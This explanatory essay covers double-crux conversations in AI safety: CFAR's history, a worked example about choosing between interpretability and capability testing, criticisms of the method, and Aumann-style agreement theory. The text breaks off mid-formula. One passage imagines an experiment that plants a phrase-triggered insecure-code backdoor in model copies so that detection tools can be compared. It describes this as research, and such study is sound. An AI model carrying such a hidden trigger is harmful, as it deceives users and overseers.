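# Cruxes and One-on-One Conversations as a Way to Change Researchers' Minds about AI Safety Priorities

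## What cruxes are and why AI safety researchers talk one-on-one

A crux is a belief that someone's view on a disputed question depends on. If they came to think the crux was false, they would change their view. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction, use one-on-one conversations to find the cruxes behind their disagreements. They hope that two people who have found the cruxes can drop the rest of the argument, and that one or both will then change their views and perhaps what they work on.

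Most of these disagreements concern AI safety priorities, meaning judgements about how serious the risks from AI are, which risks matter most, and which research a person should therefore do. A machine-learning professor who regards the danger as science fiction disagrees about priorities with a safety researcher who left another career because of it. Two safety researchers who both expect harm from AI also disagree about priorities if they would spend the next grant on different problems.

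### Cruxes, double cruxes and credences

Duncan Sabien (2016), in *Double Crux*, explained the idea with two people who disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. If they only trade conclusions, they will get nowhere. But the supporter may believe that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and may be ready to stop supporting uniforms if that belief turns out to be false. The belief is then a crux for the supporter. The opponent may think it is false but be ready to accept uniforms if it turned out to be true, which would make it a crux for the opponent as well. A claim that is a crux for both people, and on which they disagree, is called a double crux, as is the technique of searching for one.

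Two people who find a double crux about school uniforms both accept that if uniforms blur class distinctions, schools should have them, and if they don't, schools shouldn't. This doesn't settle whether students should wear uniforms, but Sabien already counts it as a win because the remaining question is narrower and somebody could study it.

Winning an argument may not change the other person's mind. In Sabien's later handbook chapter, also titled *Double Crux*, the defender of a school dress code sees clear evidence that it neither reduces distraction nor softens class divisions. The defender may then stop supporting the dress code, or may discover other, unstated reasons for wanting it. Similarly, Pablo notes in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on cruxes that critics often go on rejecting a view after someone has fully answered their objection.

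Few people are simply for or against a claim about AI, so the other terms describe degrees of belief. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and an update is a change in credence after new evidence or argument. Sabien counts two people as disagreeing if one thinks something is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. In these terms, a crux is a claim whose truth or falsity would greatly change a person's credence in another claim.

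For example, suppose both people would be 90% confident that uniforms are good policy if the claim about clothes were true, and 20% confident if it were false. The supporter is 80% confident in the claim, so their confidence in the policy should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. The opponent is 20% confident in the claim, so theirs should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%. Their disagreement about the claim accounts for the whole 42-point gap, and a conclusive study of it would move both people to 90% or both to 20%. If the two conditional figures were 60% and 55% instead, the same study would hardly change either person's confidence in the policy.

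Real opinions often don't rest on a single crux. Sabien says two people might each have something like eight joint cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, and advises them to say so and carry on. An opinion that rests on many small considerations may have no crux.

### Where the technique came from

Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. CFAR belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better and who took an early interest in the dangers of AI. Many of them read the forum LessWrong. Sabien's 2016 essay described the technique as a "folk recipe" still in flux, and credited Julia Galef, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and others with experiments on it. The essay ends by recommending double crux for hard subjects such as existential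 risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

At first, people mostly learned the technique by word of mouth in circles close to CFAR, according to the LessWrong post *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*. CFAR's workshops then spread it further. In a December 2025 retrospective for CFAR, Salamon counts about 1,900 guests at programmes of four and a half days or longer. She credits the organisation with spreading the concept among rationalists and effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Some guests went on to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

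Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. CFAR therefore had a stake in what people concluded while it was teaching them to ask what would change their minds. Salamon now complains that the old workshops tried to do something "to" their guests, and that she judged guests largely by whether they might do good AI safety work or otherwise help the cause. After some quiet years, CFAR became active again in mid-2025 (CFAR, 2025) and has since resumed running workshops.

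As for whether double crux works, Sabien's handbook chapter admits that it "has yet to receive formal study".

### Three uses in AI safety

Many of the conversations aim to persuade machine-learning researchers who are new to the subject. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* ranks field-building, work meant to bring more people into AI safety, among the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Talking one-on-one is a form of field-building that takes few resources. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations he had, mostly with PhD students, during his graduate studies in Tübingen.

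Double crux is least suited to talks with newcomers. Sabien distinguishes a strong version, in which both people know the method and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which only one of them does. A talk with a newcomer is nearly always the weak version, and one person usually arrives with a conclusion they want the other to accept. Sabien warns that people can "smell it" when someone is only pretending to act in good faith. Hobbhahn learned a similar lesson by trial and error. He stopped trying to convince academics that they should work on AI safety and began explaining why some people do, which made him more open to criticism. He also learned from them about relevant academic research that was new to him.

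Established safety researchers disagree about many things, and they use cruxes to settle disputes among themselves. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with its own goals takes over from humans, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to look roughly like the large language models of the day, while four expected something quite different. The experts had no consensus on the field's past mistakes.

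These counts are rough because not every topic came up in every interview. McLean also chose people partly for diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the split. On the other hand, nobody from MIRI or with a similar outlook took part, so one well-known camp is missing. Disputes like these are much closer to what Sabien had in mind than a pitch to a sceptical professor, because both people have worked out their reasons and either could be wrong.

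Cruxes can also help people who already take the risks seriously choose what to do about them. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to a student club at Stanford, Buck Shlegeris (2020) set out the beliefs that kept him in the field, including that AI able to do everything humans can do would transform the world, that it could plausibly arrive within 50 years, and that nothing equally drastic was likely to come first. If he thought that whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) would come sooner than such AI, he would give AI safety a lower priority. He also noted that his first crux had an unstated condition about price. He argued that a machine with human abilities would hardly change the world at $500,000 an hour but would change it enormously at $10 an hour.

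Shlegeris could do this without an opponent because he was willing to say what would make him leave. An adviser on a careers call tries to get the same kind of answer from someone else, and Gates's organisation Arkose set up such calls for people with machine-learning experience. Written advice seems to be a poor substitute. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, an account of calls with professionals outside the field, concludes that a guide or a job board is not enough because newcomers need guidance from someone who knows the field well.

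### Why they talk in private

A paper or lecture reaches more people for less effort than private conversations do. The most common reason for preferring conversations is that objections differ from person to person, and no single lecture deals with all of them. Hobbhahn found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive. PhD students could follow the technical argument but had often committed to another line of research. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful and some were intrigued. A few people thought AI safety meant self-driving cars. Many more worried about governments using AI for surveillance than about AI systems doing harm that nobody intended.

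Sometimes no argument about AI would remove the obstacle. *AI Safety* (2024) is a blog post by someone who had recently received a call about these risks. The blogger had hardly thought about the philosophy and found superintelligence hard to reason about, and so gave great weight to agreement among apparent experts. For such a person, the crux may be what philosophers and computer scientists think, and an hour on how machine learning works would not address it. Such a crux also encourages deference, which means adopting a view because trusted people hold it, without having checked the reasons.

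McLean ran the interviews partly because many of the field's ideas "are not written down anywhere" and exist in people's heads or in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. A commenter on *Taking AI risk seriously*, a forum post about how to enter the field, likewise warned that research is hard without talking to people, since important considerations often stay implicit or private. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes part of the problem to researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Academics may also dismiss ideas that are written up only as blog posts. When Hobbhahn sent PhD students and postdocs a blog post, they tended not to take it seriously, but they did take a paper seriously, even before peer review.

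In *Public Positions and Private Guts*, a short online talk from 2020, Vaniver describes another drawback of public argument. Speakers in a debate choose points that will work on the audience, whereas in a double crux each person looks for whatever would change their own mind, even if only two percent of onlookers would care about it. To show how stated and real reasons can differ, Vaniver gives the example of a student who has an airtight case for finishing a PhD but a mysterious lack of interest in the dissertation. The real reasons for continuing may be a family that respects education and a fear of being a quitter. People are more likely to admit such reasons to one listener than to an audience.

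Vael Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, adds that established researchers have worked-out views of the world and will change them only through real dialogue. Gates compares the interviews to therapy because the relationship between the two people affects how open the discussion is, regardless of how good the arguments are. This is a practical reason to meet in person, but also a reason to be cautious about the results, since a friendly and well-informed interviewer might win agreement for a weak argument.

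### Four outcomes to keep apart

People may mean different things when they say a conversation "worked". The easiest to measure is a changed belief, because an interviewer can ask for a credence before and after the talk and compare the two. But the person gives the second answer while the interviewer is still there, so politeness or the freshness of the argument may account for part of the difference.

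A researcher might be persuaded in a conversation but return to the old view within months, after talking to colleagues, so only a follow-up can detect a lasting change. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates considers lasting change separately, asking whether facts about a researcher help predict if a conversation will still have effects months later.

It is harder to change what researchers work on than what they believe. Hobbhahn reports that even academics who agreed that AI safety was a big problem and knew they could contribute "rarely change their actions". They needed publications, and many preferred to redescribe their existing topic to sound like safety research. Vaniver also mentions people who talked as if they took AI safety seriously but did not act on it. Hobbhahn does, however, know of people who entered the field because of conversations with him.

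One way to study changes in what researchers work on is to ask people in the field how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023, in which a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the main influences on their careers. Such surveys can show that conversations mattered to people who entered the field, but they leave out everyone who had the same conversations and went back to their old jobs. They also don't establish a conversation's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made to what would have happened otherwise, because someone already moving towards AI safety might have ended up working on it anyway.

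Greater accuracy is also different from wider agreement. When CFAR openly shifted its focus to AI safety in December 2016, it said the field suffered more from poor collective thinking than from a shortage of people endorsing its views, and it adopted the slogan "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the credence and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. One commenter feared the new focus would instead add to the pressure on people to accept the community's consensus that AI safety matters.

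Two people can converge without becoming more accurate, because convergence means only that the gap between their credences narrows. Suppose one person puts a claim at 60% and another puts it at 90%, and the second comes down to 60%. If the claim turns out to be true, the second person's Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, so reaching agreement has made their forecast worse. Forecasts about AI risk can seldom be checked this way. *AI Safety* says that few of the empirical questions about existential risk have answers that anyone could find even in principle, and that some of the answerable ones may be easy only in hindsight.

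## How a crux conversation is conducted

CFAR's handbook breaks double crux into five steps. Two people find a disagreement, make it concrete, look for beliefs that are cruxes for both of them, check those beliefs by imagining each possible answer, and then start again on the narrower question. Sabien recommends using pencil and paper and allowing plenty of time.

CFAR wrote the five steps to go with an hour-long lecture and practice exercises, so the steps leave a lot out. Eli Tyre, the CFAR instructor who has taught the technique most, has filled some of the gaps. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre describes four moves for a facilitator, a third person who steers the conversation. In *New post*, a later list of opinions, Tyre no longer endorses going through the steps in order.

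Suppose Ruth does interpretability research, which means studying the inside of a neural network to work out what it is computing. Her colleague Marek thinks she should leave for a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A third colleague, Jo, has agreed to facilitate their conversation.

### Finding the disagreement and making it concrete

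CFAR advises people to write down their own views before they hear their partner's, so that neither anchors on the other's. So Jo asks Ruth and Marek to write down, without conferring, how likely it is that Ruth would do more good on the testing team. Ruth writes 25% and Marek writes 80%.

Stating probabilities as numbers can reveal disagreements that words hide. Sabien repeats a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. They turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

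Next they make the dispute concrete, preferably as a choice between actions. In CFAR's example, it is easier to decide how to split the next $10,000 between research and advertising than to decide which matters more. Ruth and Marek start with "interpretability matters more than testing", which they could argue about at length. When Jo asks Marek what he wants Ruth to do, he says that the testing team has a one-year post starting in January. Ruth had thought he was telling her to give up her field for good. They write down a new question: should Ruth take the post instead of renewing her interpretability grant?

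If Ruth had been willing to go for a year all along, the conversation could have ended there. Tyre estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people make them specific, and that specificity accounts for about 60% of the technique's power. Both figures are Tyre's impressions as a teacher. Tyre also warns that if two people agree about all the facts and specific cases but still feel differently about the question, they have probably missed something.

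### Looking for cruxes

Ruth still doesn't want the post, so Jo asks why. Ruth says that tests only show what a model does, never why. Marek disagrees and has three counterexamples ready.

Before Marek can use his counterexamples, Jo goes through the first two moves in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. Jo restates Ruth's point until she agrees that the restatement is right, and then checks whether it is a crux for her. Jo asks whether she would take the post if she learned tomorrow that tests could show why a model behaves as it does. Ruth thinks about it and says she wouldn't. She believes what she said about tests, but her decision doesn't depend on it, so Marek doesn't need to raise his counterexamples.

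Ruth tries again, saying that her time is worth more in interpretability. This passes Jo's check, because Ruth would take the post if she stopped believing it. But it only restates the dispute. Someone who had practised with Tyre had the same problem when disagreeing about whether advertising does more harm than good. The pair's crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are, which felt "sideways" to the participant and no deeper than the original question. The participant suggested finding several cruxes and continuing with the most substantive one.

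Some people can't say why they hold a view. CFAR suggests that they instead describe the better world they expect if they get their way. Jo asks Ruth what she hopes will have happened in two years if she stays. Ruth describes a company using her tools to find a fault in a model after every outside test had missed it. She decides her crux is that interpretability will be useful in practice.

Jo now makes the other two moves, which establish that Marek doesn't believe interpretability will be useful in practice, and that he would stop telling Ruth to leave if he came to believe it. They seem to have found a double crux, but "useful in practice" is so vague that in two years they could each claim to have been right.

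So they turn it into an experiment. A colleague will take ten copies of a model and train a hidden fault into some of them, such as a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Ruth and an experienced tester will each have a week to sort the faulty copies from the sound ones, Ruth with her tools and the tester using only the models' answers. The crux is now whether Ruth will classify at least two more copies correctly than the tester. Ruth puts the probability at 70% and Marek puts it at 20%.

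In real conversations each move can take fifteen minutes. People rarely state their point in one sentence, so the facilitator has to find a short version that the speaker agrees with enthusiastically. Tyre finds that double cruxes usually come up when one person checks whether a point the other has just made is a crux for them, and less often from comparing lists written separately. The lists are still useful as a record of what each person thought before the conversation.

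A crux that only one person holds can be worth pursuing too. CFAR says that if one person has clear cruxes and the other is floundering, they can concentrate on the first person's. One of Tyre's readers often uses single cruxes on their own, stating a view and what would change it.

A belief can also pass the crux check without being the reason for the view. Another reader pointed out that someone might form a claim like Ruth's after reaching the conclusion it supports. Ruth may have gone into interpretability because she enjoys it and only later come to expect it to be useful. Evidence against its usefulness should still lower her confidence, but it wouldn't change her original reason for choosing the field.

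### Imagining each answer

In the fourth step, which Sabien calls "resonate", the two people imagine the crux turning out each way and check for any unspoken hesitation about what they said would follow.

Ruth imagines that the tester does as well as she does. She ought to feel ready to take the post, but she thinks of a doctoral student whose project depends on her until June. She hadn't mentioned this before because she hadn't thought of it as an argument about AI safety. Marek rings the testing team, which agrees to wait until July.

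Then Marek imagines that Ruth's tools win easily. He finds he would still want her to go if nobody else on the testing team understood the inside of a model. He would drop his advice only if her tools won and the team could find another suitable person. Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux and says such cruxes are common. A reader who had taken CFAR's training replied that the training had completely ignored conjunctive cruxes.

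They write down what they now agree on. If Ruth's tools don't beat the tester, she will take the post in July. If they do, and the team has another good candidate, she will stay. If they do but the team has nobody else, she and Marek will still disagree. Without this step, they might both have found reasons to ignore the experiment's result.

### Going deeper, and when to stop talking

Finally, Ruth and Marek repeat the search for cruxes, this time on their disagreement about the experiment. Ruth expects to win because her tools have worked on small models. Marek doubts that results on small models carry over to large ones. If that is a crux for both of them, they may be able to settle it in an afternoon by reading other people's results, before anyone trains a faulty model. Tyre says it "is like magic" to go down a chain of double cruxes, settle the last one and come back up to find that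 you have changed your mind.

People in a crux conversation can easily neglect reading. One reader of Sabien's chapter described practitioners of the technique who argued about whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, although none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for cruxes when they should have consulted a textbook.

The experiment could also mislead both of them. Ten models is a small sample, and faults a colleague has planted may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. If Ruth and Marek both overlook these problems, they will agree for a bad reason.

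Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for real disputes. Most of that time goes to dealing with defensiveness and translating between the two people's ways of thinking, and less to finding the cruxes. Tyre strongly recommends a facilitator for almost any difficult conversation, because the participants are too busy thinking about the subject to keep track of where the discussion is going. With three people, two should work through the disagreement first, and then one of them should talk to the third. CFAR instead suggests that whichever of the three is least active try to work out how the other two are talking past each other. When that person offers a translation, they are drawn back into the discussion and someone else takes over the role.

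People working on AI safety have used facilitators for their own disputes. Tyre and three others facilitated a three-day conversation between the researchers Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant. Tyre says that both found it helpful.

### A real list of cruxes

Ruth's cruxes are tidy because they are invented. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris listed five of his own and said how confident he was in each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

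| Crux | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI would transform a world like today's if it were cheap | 95% |
| It could plausibly arrive within 50 years, before any other change as drastic | 60% |
| Thinking ahead about it can do good | 70% |
| Developers might use good safety solutions if they had them | 70% |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 14%. Shlegeris noted afterwards that this was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for his work.

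He was open about which parts were weak, calling the third crux "kind of sketchy" and welcoming challenges to it. He said that most problems solve themselves. For example, nobody needs to campaign for enough food on a spaceship to Mars, because the crew won't want to starve. To keep the crux, he had to explain why AI safety was different. One of his reasons was an analogy with computer security, where early design decisions can make it much harder to show later that a system is secure.

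Shlegeris's fifth crux rested partly on deference. MIRI, where he worked, did not disclose its research by default, so he couldn't defend it in detail. When a student asked how he chose his technical work, he said he mostly relied on the judgement of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Someone with a technical objection to the research might therefore have had to persuade Soares before Shlegeris would change course. Earlier in the talk, Shlegeris had told the students to write down such steps openly, even when their only justification was that other people seemed smart.

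Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the first two beliefs were cruxes for him too but the last three were not. He expected safety research to help in other ways, since it could also train people who would solve the problems later, establish safety researchers as the people AI developers should consult, and help show which systems were too risky to use. Shlegeris agreed that these benefits were plausible and important. So although both favoured AI safety research, proof that nobody could solve the technical problems in advance would have undermined Shlegeris's case for his work but left much of Shah's intact.

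The second crux turned out to be vague, but one reader clarified it with a number, which settled in two comments what could have become a long argument about forecasting. Another reader had doubted the crux because AI might be a long way off. The reply was that, on timing alone, the respondent would give up the crux only if the chance of transformative AI within 50 years were below about 10%. The doubter had taken "plausibly soonish" to mean that such AI would arrive within a few decades by default, and accepted the clarification.

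### Do serious disagreements have cruxes?

Lewis (2017) argues in *Contra double crux* that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. Most people's credence in a complicated claim rests on many considerations, and changing their mind about any one wouldn't overturn it. An atheist who decided that the existence of evil was no argument against God would probably still be an atheist, and a believer who decided it was a good argument might still believe for other reasons. Lewis thought the same was true of whether MIRI was doing good work.

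One person's crux may not be a crux for the other. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI if he lost his bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about MIRI's research, but Shulman might lose the bet and still think well of MIRI. People may also agree on which view a piece of evidence supports and disagree only about how much it should count.

In the discussion that followed, Lewis suggested that finding a crux should worry people, because someone whose view on a controversial subject depends on one consideration may be giving it too much weight. In Lewis's view, they should ask experts whether it is really that important.

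Lewis also proposed a test, based on the rule that if a belief can only be true when its crux is true, nobody should be more confident in the belief than in the crux. If someone is 80% sure that they should work on AI safety but only 60% sure of a claim they call a crux for it, at least 20 points of their confidence must come from cases in which the claim is false, so their belief doesn't depend on it. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of five to one, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by skilled people would fail this test. Shlegeris's 14% passes because he got it by multiplying. His greater enthusiasm may mean that he had other reasons, perhaps the ones Shah gave, or that he thought a one-in-seven chance of being useful was worth a career.

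Lewis preferred the way good philosophers disagree. Each person offers the considerations that most affect their credence, and the two discuss them in order of how much they could change someone's mind. They move on when a topic stops being productive, and often stop talking to read. Lewis agreed that a collaborative attitude and willingness to be wrong are valuable, but thought people who already had them gained nothing more from looking for double cruxes.

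Sabien replied that Lewis had ignored the several hundred people CFAR had taught at workshops. Many were surprised by how often they found double cruxes, though Sabien conceded that plenty of others had asked for help and still left confused. Sabien described double crux as a way to get people started, but allowed that other CFAR staff might disagree. Sabien expected an hour or two of teaching to help more than a third of students, and thought it might give them 5% to 25% of the skill of Lewis's philosophers. Sabien thought it unfair to compare an afternoon class with thousands of hours of practice.

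This is a reasonable defence of the class, but it relies on what the students said about it. Lewis answered that alternative medicine has plenty of satisfied customers too, and that people who have paid thousands for a workshop may be inclined to think it worked. In CFAR's data, about half of participants found a double crux, and those who did tended to rate the conversation as more valuable. But an easy, friendly conversation might produce both the crux and the good rating. Sabien's own chapter admits the lack of formal study, so neither side could point to a trial.

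Tyre agreed with much of the criticism. Tyre had seen double crux settle disputes completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, who knew the method very well. In one case, two people disagreed about open borders, and one thought they would hardly change the number of immigrants. The two looked up the statistics, made a rough estimate and resolved the dispute. Tyre also accepted that people often fail to find a double crux, but said single cruxes are still very useful. To Tyre, most of the value seemed to come from using habits such as asking "what would change your mind?" in ordinary conversation, which comes close to conceding Lewis's point that the good habits produce most of the benefit.

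Tyre conceded less about how often cruxes exist. He argued that if Alice's and Bob's views each depended on 50 unrelated factors, it would be very unlikely for most of them to push Alice one way and Bob the other. If each factor were equally likely to make Alice or Bob the more favourable to the claim, the chance of 40 or more of the 50 going the same way would be about 1 in 40,000. So if the factors do line up, some belief probably connects them, and that belief is the real crux.

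The argument works best for strong disagreements, since a slight imbalance among the factors is enough to produce a mild one. The factors may also be connected by something other than a testable belief. A machine-learning professor and a safety researcher might differ on 50 points because they trust different people, or because one of them finds predictions about the distant future hard to take seriously. Tyre thinks people can usually draw out such intuitions by trying them on many examples, but admits this may sometimes fail.

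When there are many considerations, Tyre sometimes lists them all and has the pair discuss them one at a time, with a firm facilitator to stop them jumping around. Lewis recommended something similar. Sabien and Lewis disagreed partly about what counts as double crux. Sabien thought Lewis's alternative overlapped with it by about 85%, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%.

Tyre thinks double crux works best when two people have strong intuitions about a real decision that they must make together. Ruth and Marek nearly fit this description, but the decision is Ruth's. Two researchers deciding how to spend a shared grant would fit better. For a broad question such as how dangerous AI is, Lewis's approach seems the safer starting point, because each person may have a dozen reasons and share only some of them with the other.

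### When one person has a view to impart

In double crux, either person might change their mind. One of Tyre's readers introduces it as two people helping each other "each change their own mind".

Suppose Marek had instead been a recruiter for the testing team, set on filling the post. He could have asked Ruth all the same questions, learned that she was worried about her student, and arranged the July start to persuade her. But he would have had no cruxes of his own, and no experimental result would have led him to tell her to stay.

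Tyre says one person can still use parts of the method alone, by restating the other's points, asking for specifics and saying what would change their own mind. People with little interest in finding the truth are often happy to be listened to. The four moves are harder to use this way because they require the other person to consider hypotheticals. One reader doubted that anyone will seriously imagine being wrong about a deeply held belief. Another said that reasonable people resist this too, and suggested replacing tea and cancer in Tyre's practice dialogue with human-level AI and existential risk.

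A professor might have good reason to resist when a recruiter asks, "If you learned that AI could escape human control, would you change your research?", because saying yes may feel like partly committing to the change. Tyre notes that in public, admitting that a claim would change your mind can also sound like endorsing the claim. CFAR warns that to someone who already feels attacked, a request for their underlying reasons "sounds like a trap". It advises asking what the other person can see that you can't, and showing how your own beliefs might turn out to be false.

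Pointing out contradictions is risky for the same reason. Tyre finds that people rarely change their minds when they feel caught in an inconsistency. One reader objected that people who choose to double crux should want to hear about a real inconsistency at once. That seems fair for Ruth and Marek, who agreed to the method beforehand, but a professor who came to hear about AI safety hasn't.

A person can present a view without pressing it on anyone, as Hobbhahn learned to do with academics. Shlegeris told the Stanford students that he would explain the argument that convinced him, not the one that ought to convince them. The students could see which steps his conclusion depended on, and they spent much of the talk arguing against those steps.

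## What theory says about when two people should converge

CFAR's handbook draws on a mathematical ideal. In the best case, according to Sabien, two partners find a fact they can check and "end up with the same posterior belief", meaning the same credence after considering the evidence. Sabien cites Aumann's agreement theorem as one basis for double crux, but adds that CFAR relied on informal theories to extend such ideas to all kinds of disagreement.

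### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different credences in the same event if those credences are common knowledge. A person's prior is the probability they give to each possible state of the world before seeing any evidence. Credences are common knowledge when each person knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* adds the condition that both are "genuine Bayesians", people who revise their credences exactly as probability theory requires. The theorem holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

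Suppose a colleague gives Ruth and Marek an AI model that has a 50% chance of containing a hidden fault. Each privately runs a different test, and both know that each test is right 80% of the time and that the tests err independently. Ruth's test finds a fault, so her credence that the model is faulty is 80%. Marek's finds none, so his is 20%. When Ruth announces "80%", Marek can tell that her test found a fault. The two results cancel out, and he moves to 50%. When he announces that, Ruth can tell that his test found none, and she moves to 50% too. They now agree, although neither has described a test.

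If Marek's test had also found a fault, both would have started at 80% and ended at 94%. So two people who already agree can still have good reason to update, and they need not end up between their starting points. But if they had unknowingly read the same test result, they would have counted it twice by moving to 94%.

Perfect reasoners like these don't need cruxes, because they can exchange numbers without giving reasons. Real people have to explain their reasons, since a professor who hears a safety researcher say "25%" can't work out what evidence the number is based on.

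### How long agreement would take

Aumann's theorem applies once two people have common knowledge of their credences, but it doesn't include a way to reach that common knowledge. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis provided one in 1982. Two people take turns announcing their current credence, and each updates on the other's announcement, as Ruth and Marek did. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, they will agree after finitely many messages, though this could take longer than a lifetime.

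*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, found that two people need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their credences within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. To come within 25 percentage points with 75% probability, they need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²), or 64, messages. To come within 10 points with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000. Aaronson had suspected that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement takes too many messages, but these limits showed that this wasn't the reason.

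The proof tracks the square of each person's credence, averaged over all the ways the world might be. As long as the two haven't reached their target, each message leaves the listener's average square more than δε² above the speaker's. Since the average square can't exceed 1, the rises must stop after 1/(δε²) messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the result using the average squared disagreement, and shows that halving the disagreement two people will tolerate, measured this way, only about doubles the number of messages they may need.

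Doing the calculations is a bigger obstacle than exchanging the messages. Aaronson also gave a method by which people with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians. The computation it requires grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 even for the modest 25-point target. Aaronson called the procedure impractical but expected it could be improved.

His guarantee also covers only agreement, not accuracy. Aaronson pointed out that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree before exchanging any messages. The 75% is calculated from the two people's shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, they may agree on something false or fail to agree at all.

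### Which conditions fail between researchers

Two researchers can get close to common knowledge of their credences by writing them down and swapping them, but they will still be far from perfect Bayesian reasoners. A perfect reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, so an argument containing no new facts would never change their mind. Much of what people tell each other about AI risk is argument of this kind.

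Aaronson considered many other explanations for disagreement, including dishonesty, vagueness and bias, and concluded that the assumption of a common prior was most at fault. When five-year-olds go to Sunday school, he wrote, their teachers are partly setting their priors, and the children are not updating a shared prior over possible religions. People who disagree about AI may also start from different priors. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas worried participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

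The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson don't think different priors excuse disagreement. They argue that people's priors differ because of accidents, such as their genes or teachers, that are unrelated to what is true. Someone who knows they would hold the opposite opinion if born with different genes has little reason to trust the one they have. Aaronson replied that a person can calculate what they would believe under someone else's prior without being able to adopt that prior, though he denied that all priors are equally rational.

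If Hanson is right, a safety researcher and a professor who still disagree after a full exchange should conclude that at least one of them is making a mistake, whereas on Aaronson's view they may both be reasoning well. In practice they will find it hard to tell which case they are in, because what feels like a prior may come from evidence that one of them saw years ago and has forgotten.

### Nobody can expect to be moved in a known direction

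Another result doesn't need a common prior. A consistent person's credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they think it is. If C is a crux and U is the claim in dispute, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

Suppose a professor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% is about to meet a safety researcher. The professor might expect a 90% chance of leaving less worried, at 2%, and a 10% chance of hearing something alarming and leaving at 32%. This is consistent with the current estimate, because 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. But if the professor expects to leave at 10% on average, the estimate should already be 10%.

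One of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues noticed this problem in their own forecast. The sceptic had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.000001%. On a call, they guessed a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that the forecast must be too low, and raised it tenfold.

The rule also limits how likely a sceptic can think a large rise in their own estimate is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher. A larger chance would push the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%, even if every other outcome took them to zero.

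The rule applies to people's expectations about their own future beliefs. It is consistent for an organiser who finds the arguments for AI risk convincing to expect professors to leave a conversation more worried, but not for any professor to expect this of themselves.

With a common prior, however, the rule also applies to other people's estimates. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. Ruth was in the same position when she announced 80%. She saw a 68% chance that Marek's test had also been positive, which would take him to 94%, and a 32% chance that it had been negative, which would take him to 50%. The average is 80%. Hardly anyone enters an argument about AI expecting the other person's next estimate to average their own.

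### Measuring what a crux is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, compared cruxes using two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their credence in another. Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probabilities:

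KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. KL(p‖q) is how much a forecaster can expect to improve that score by switching from q to p, if p is right. Value of information averages this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U if C)‖P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U if not C)‖P(U)].

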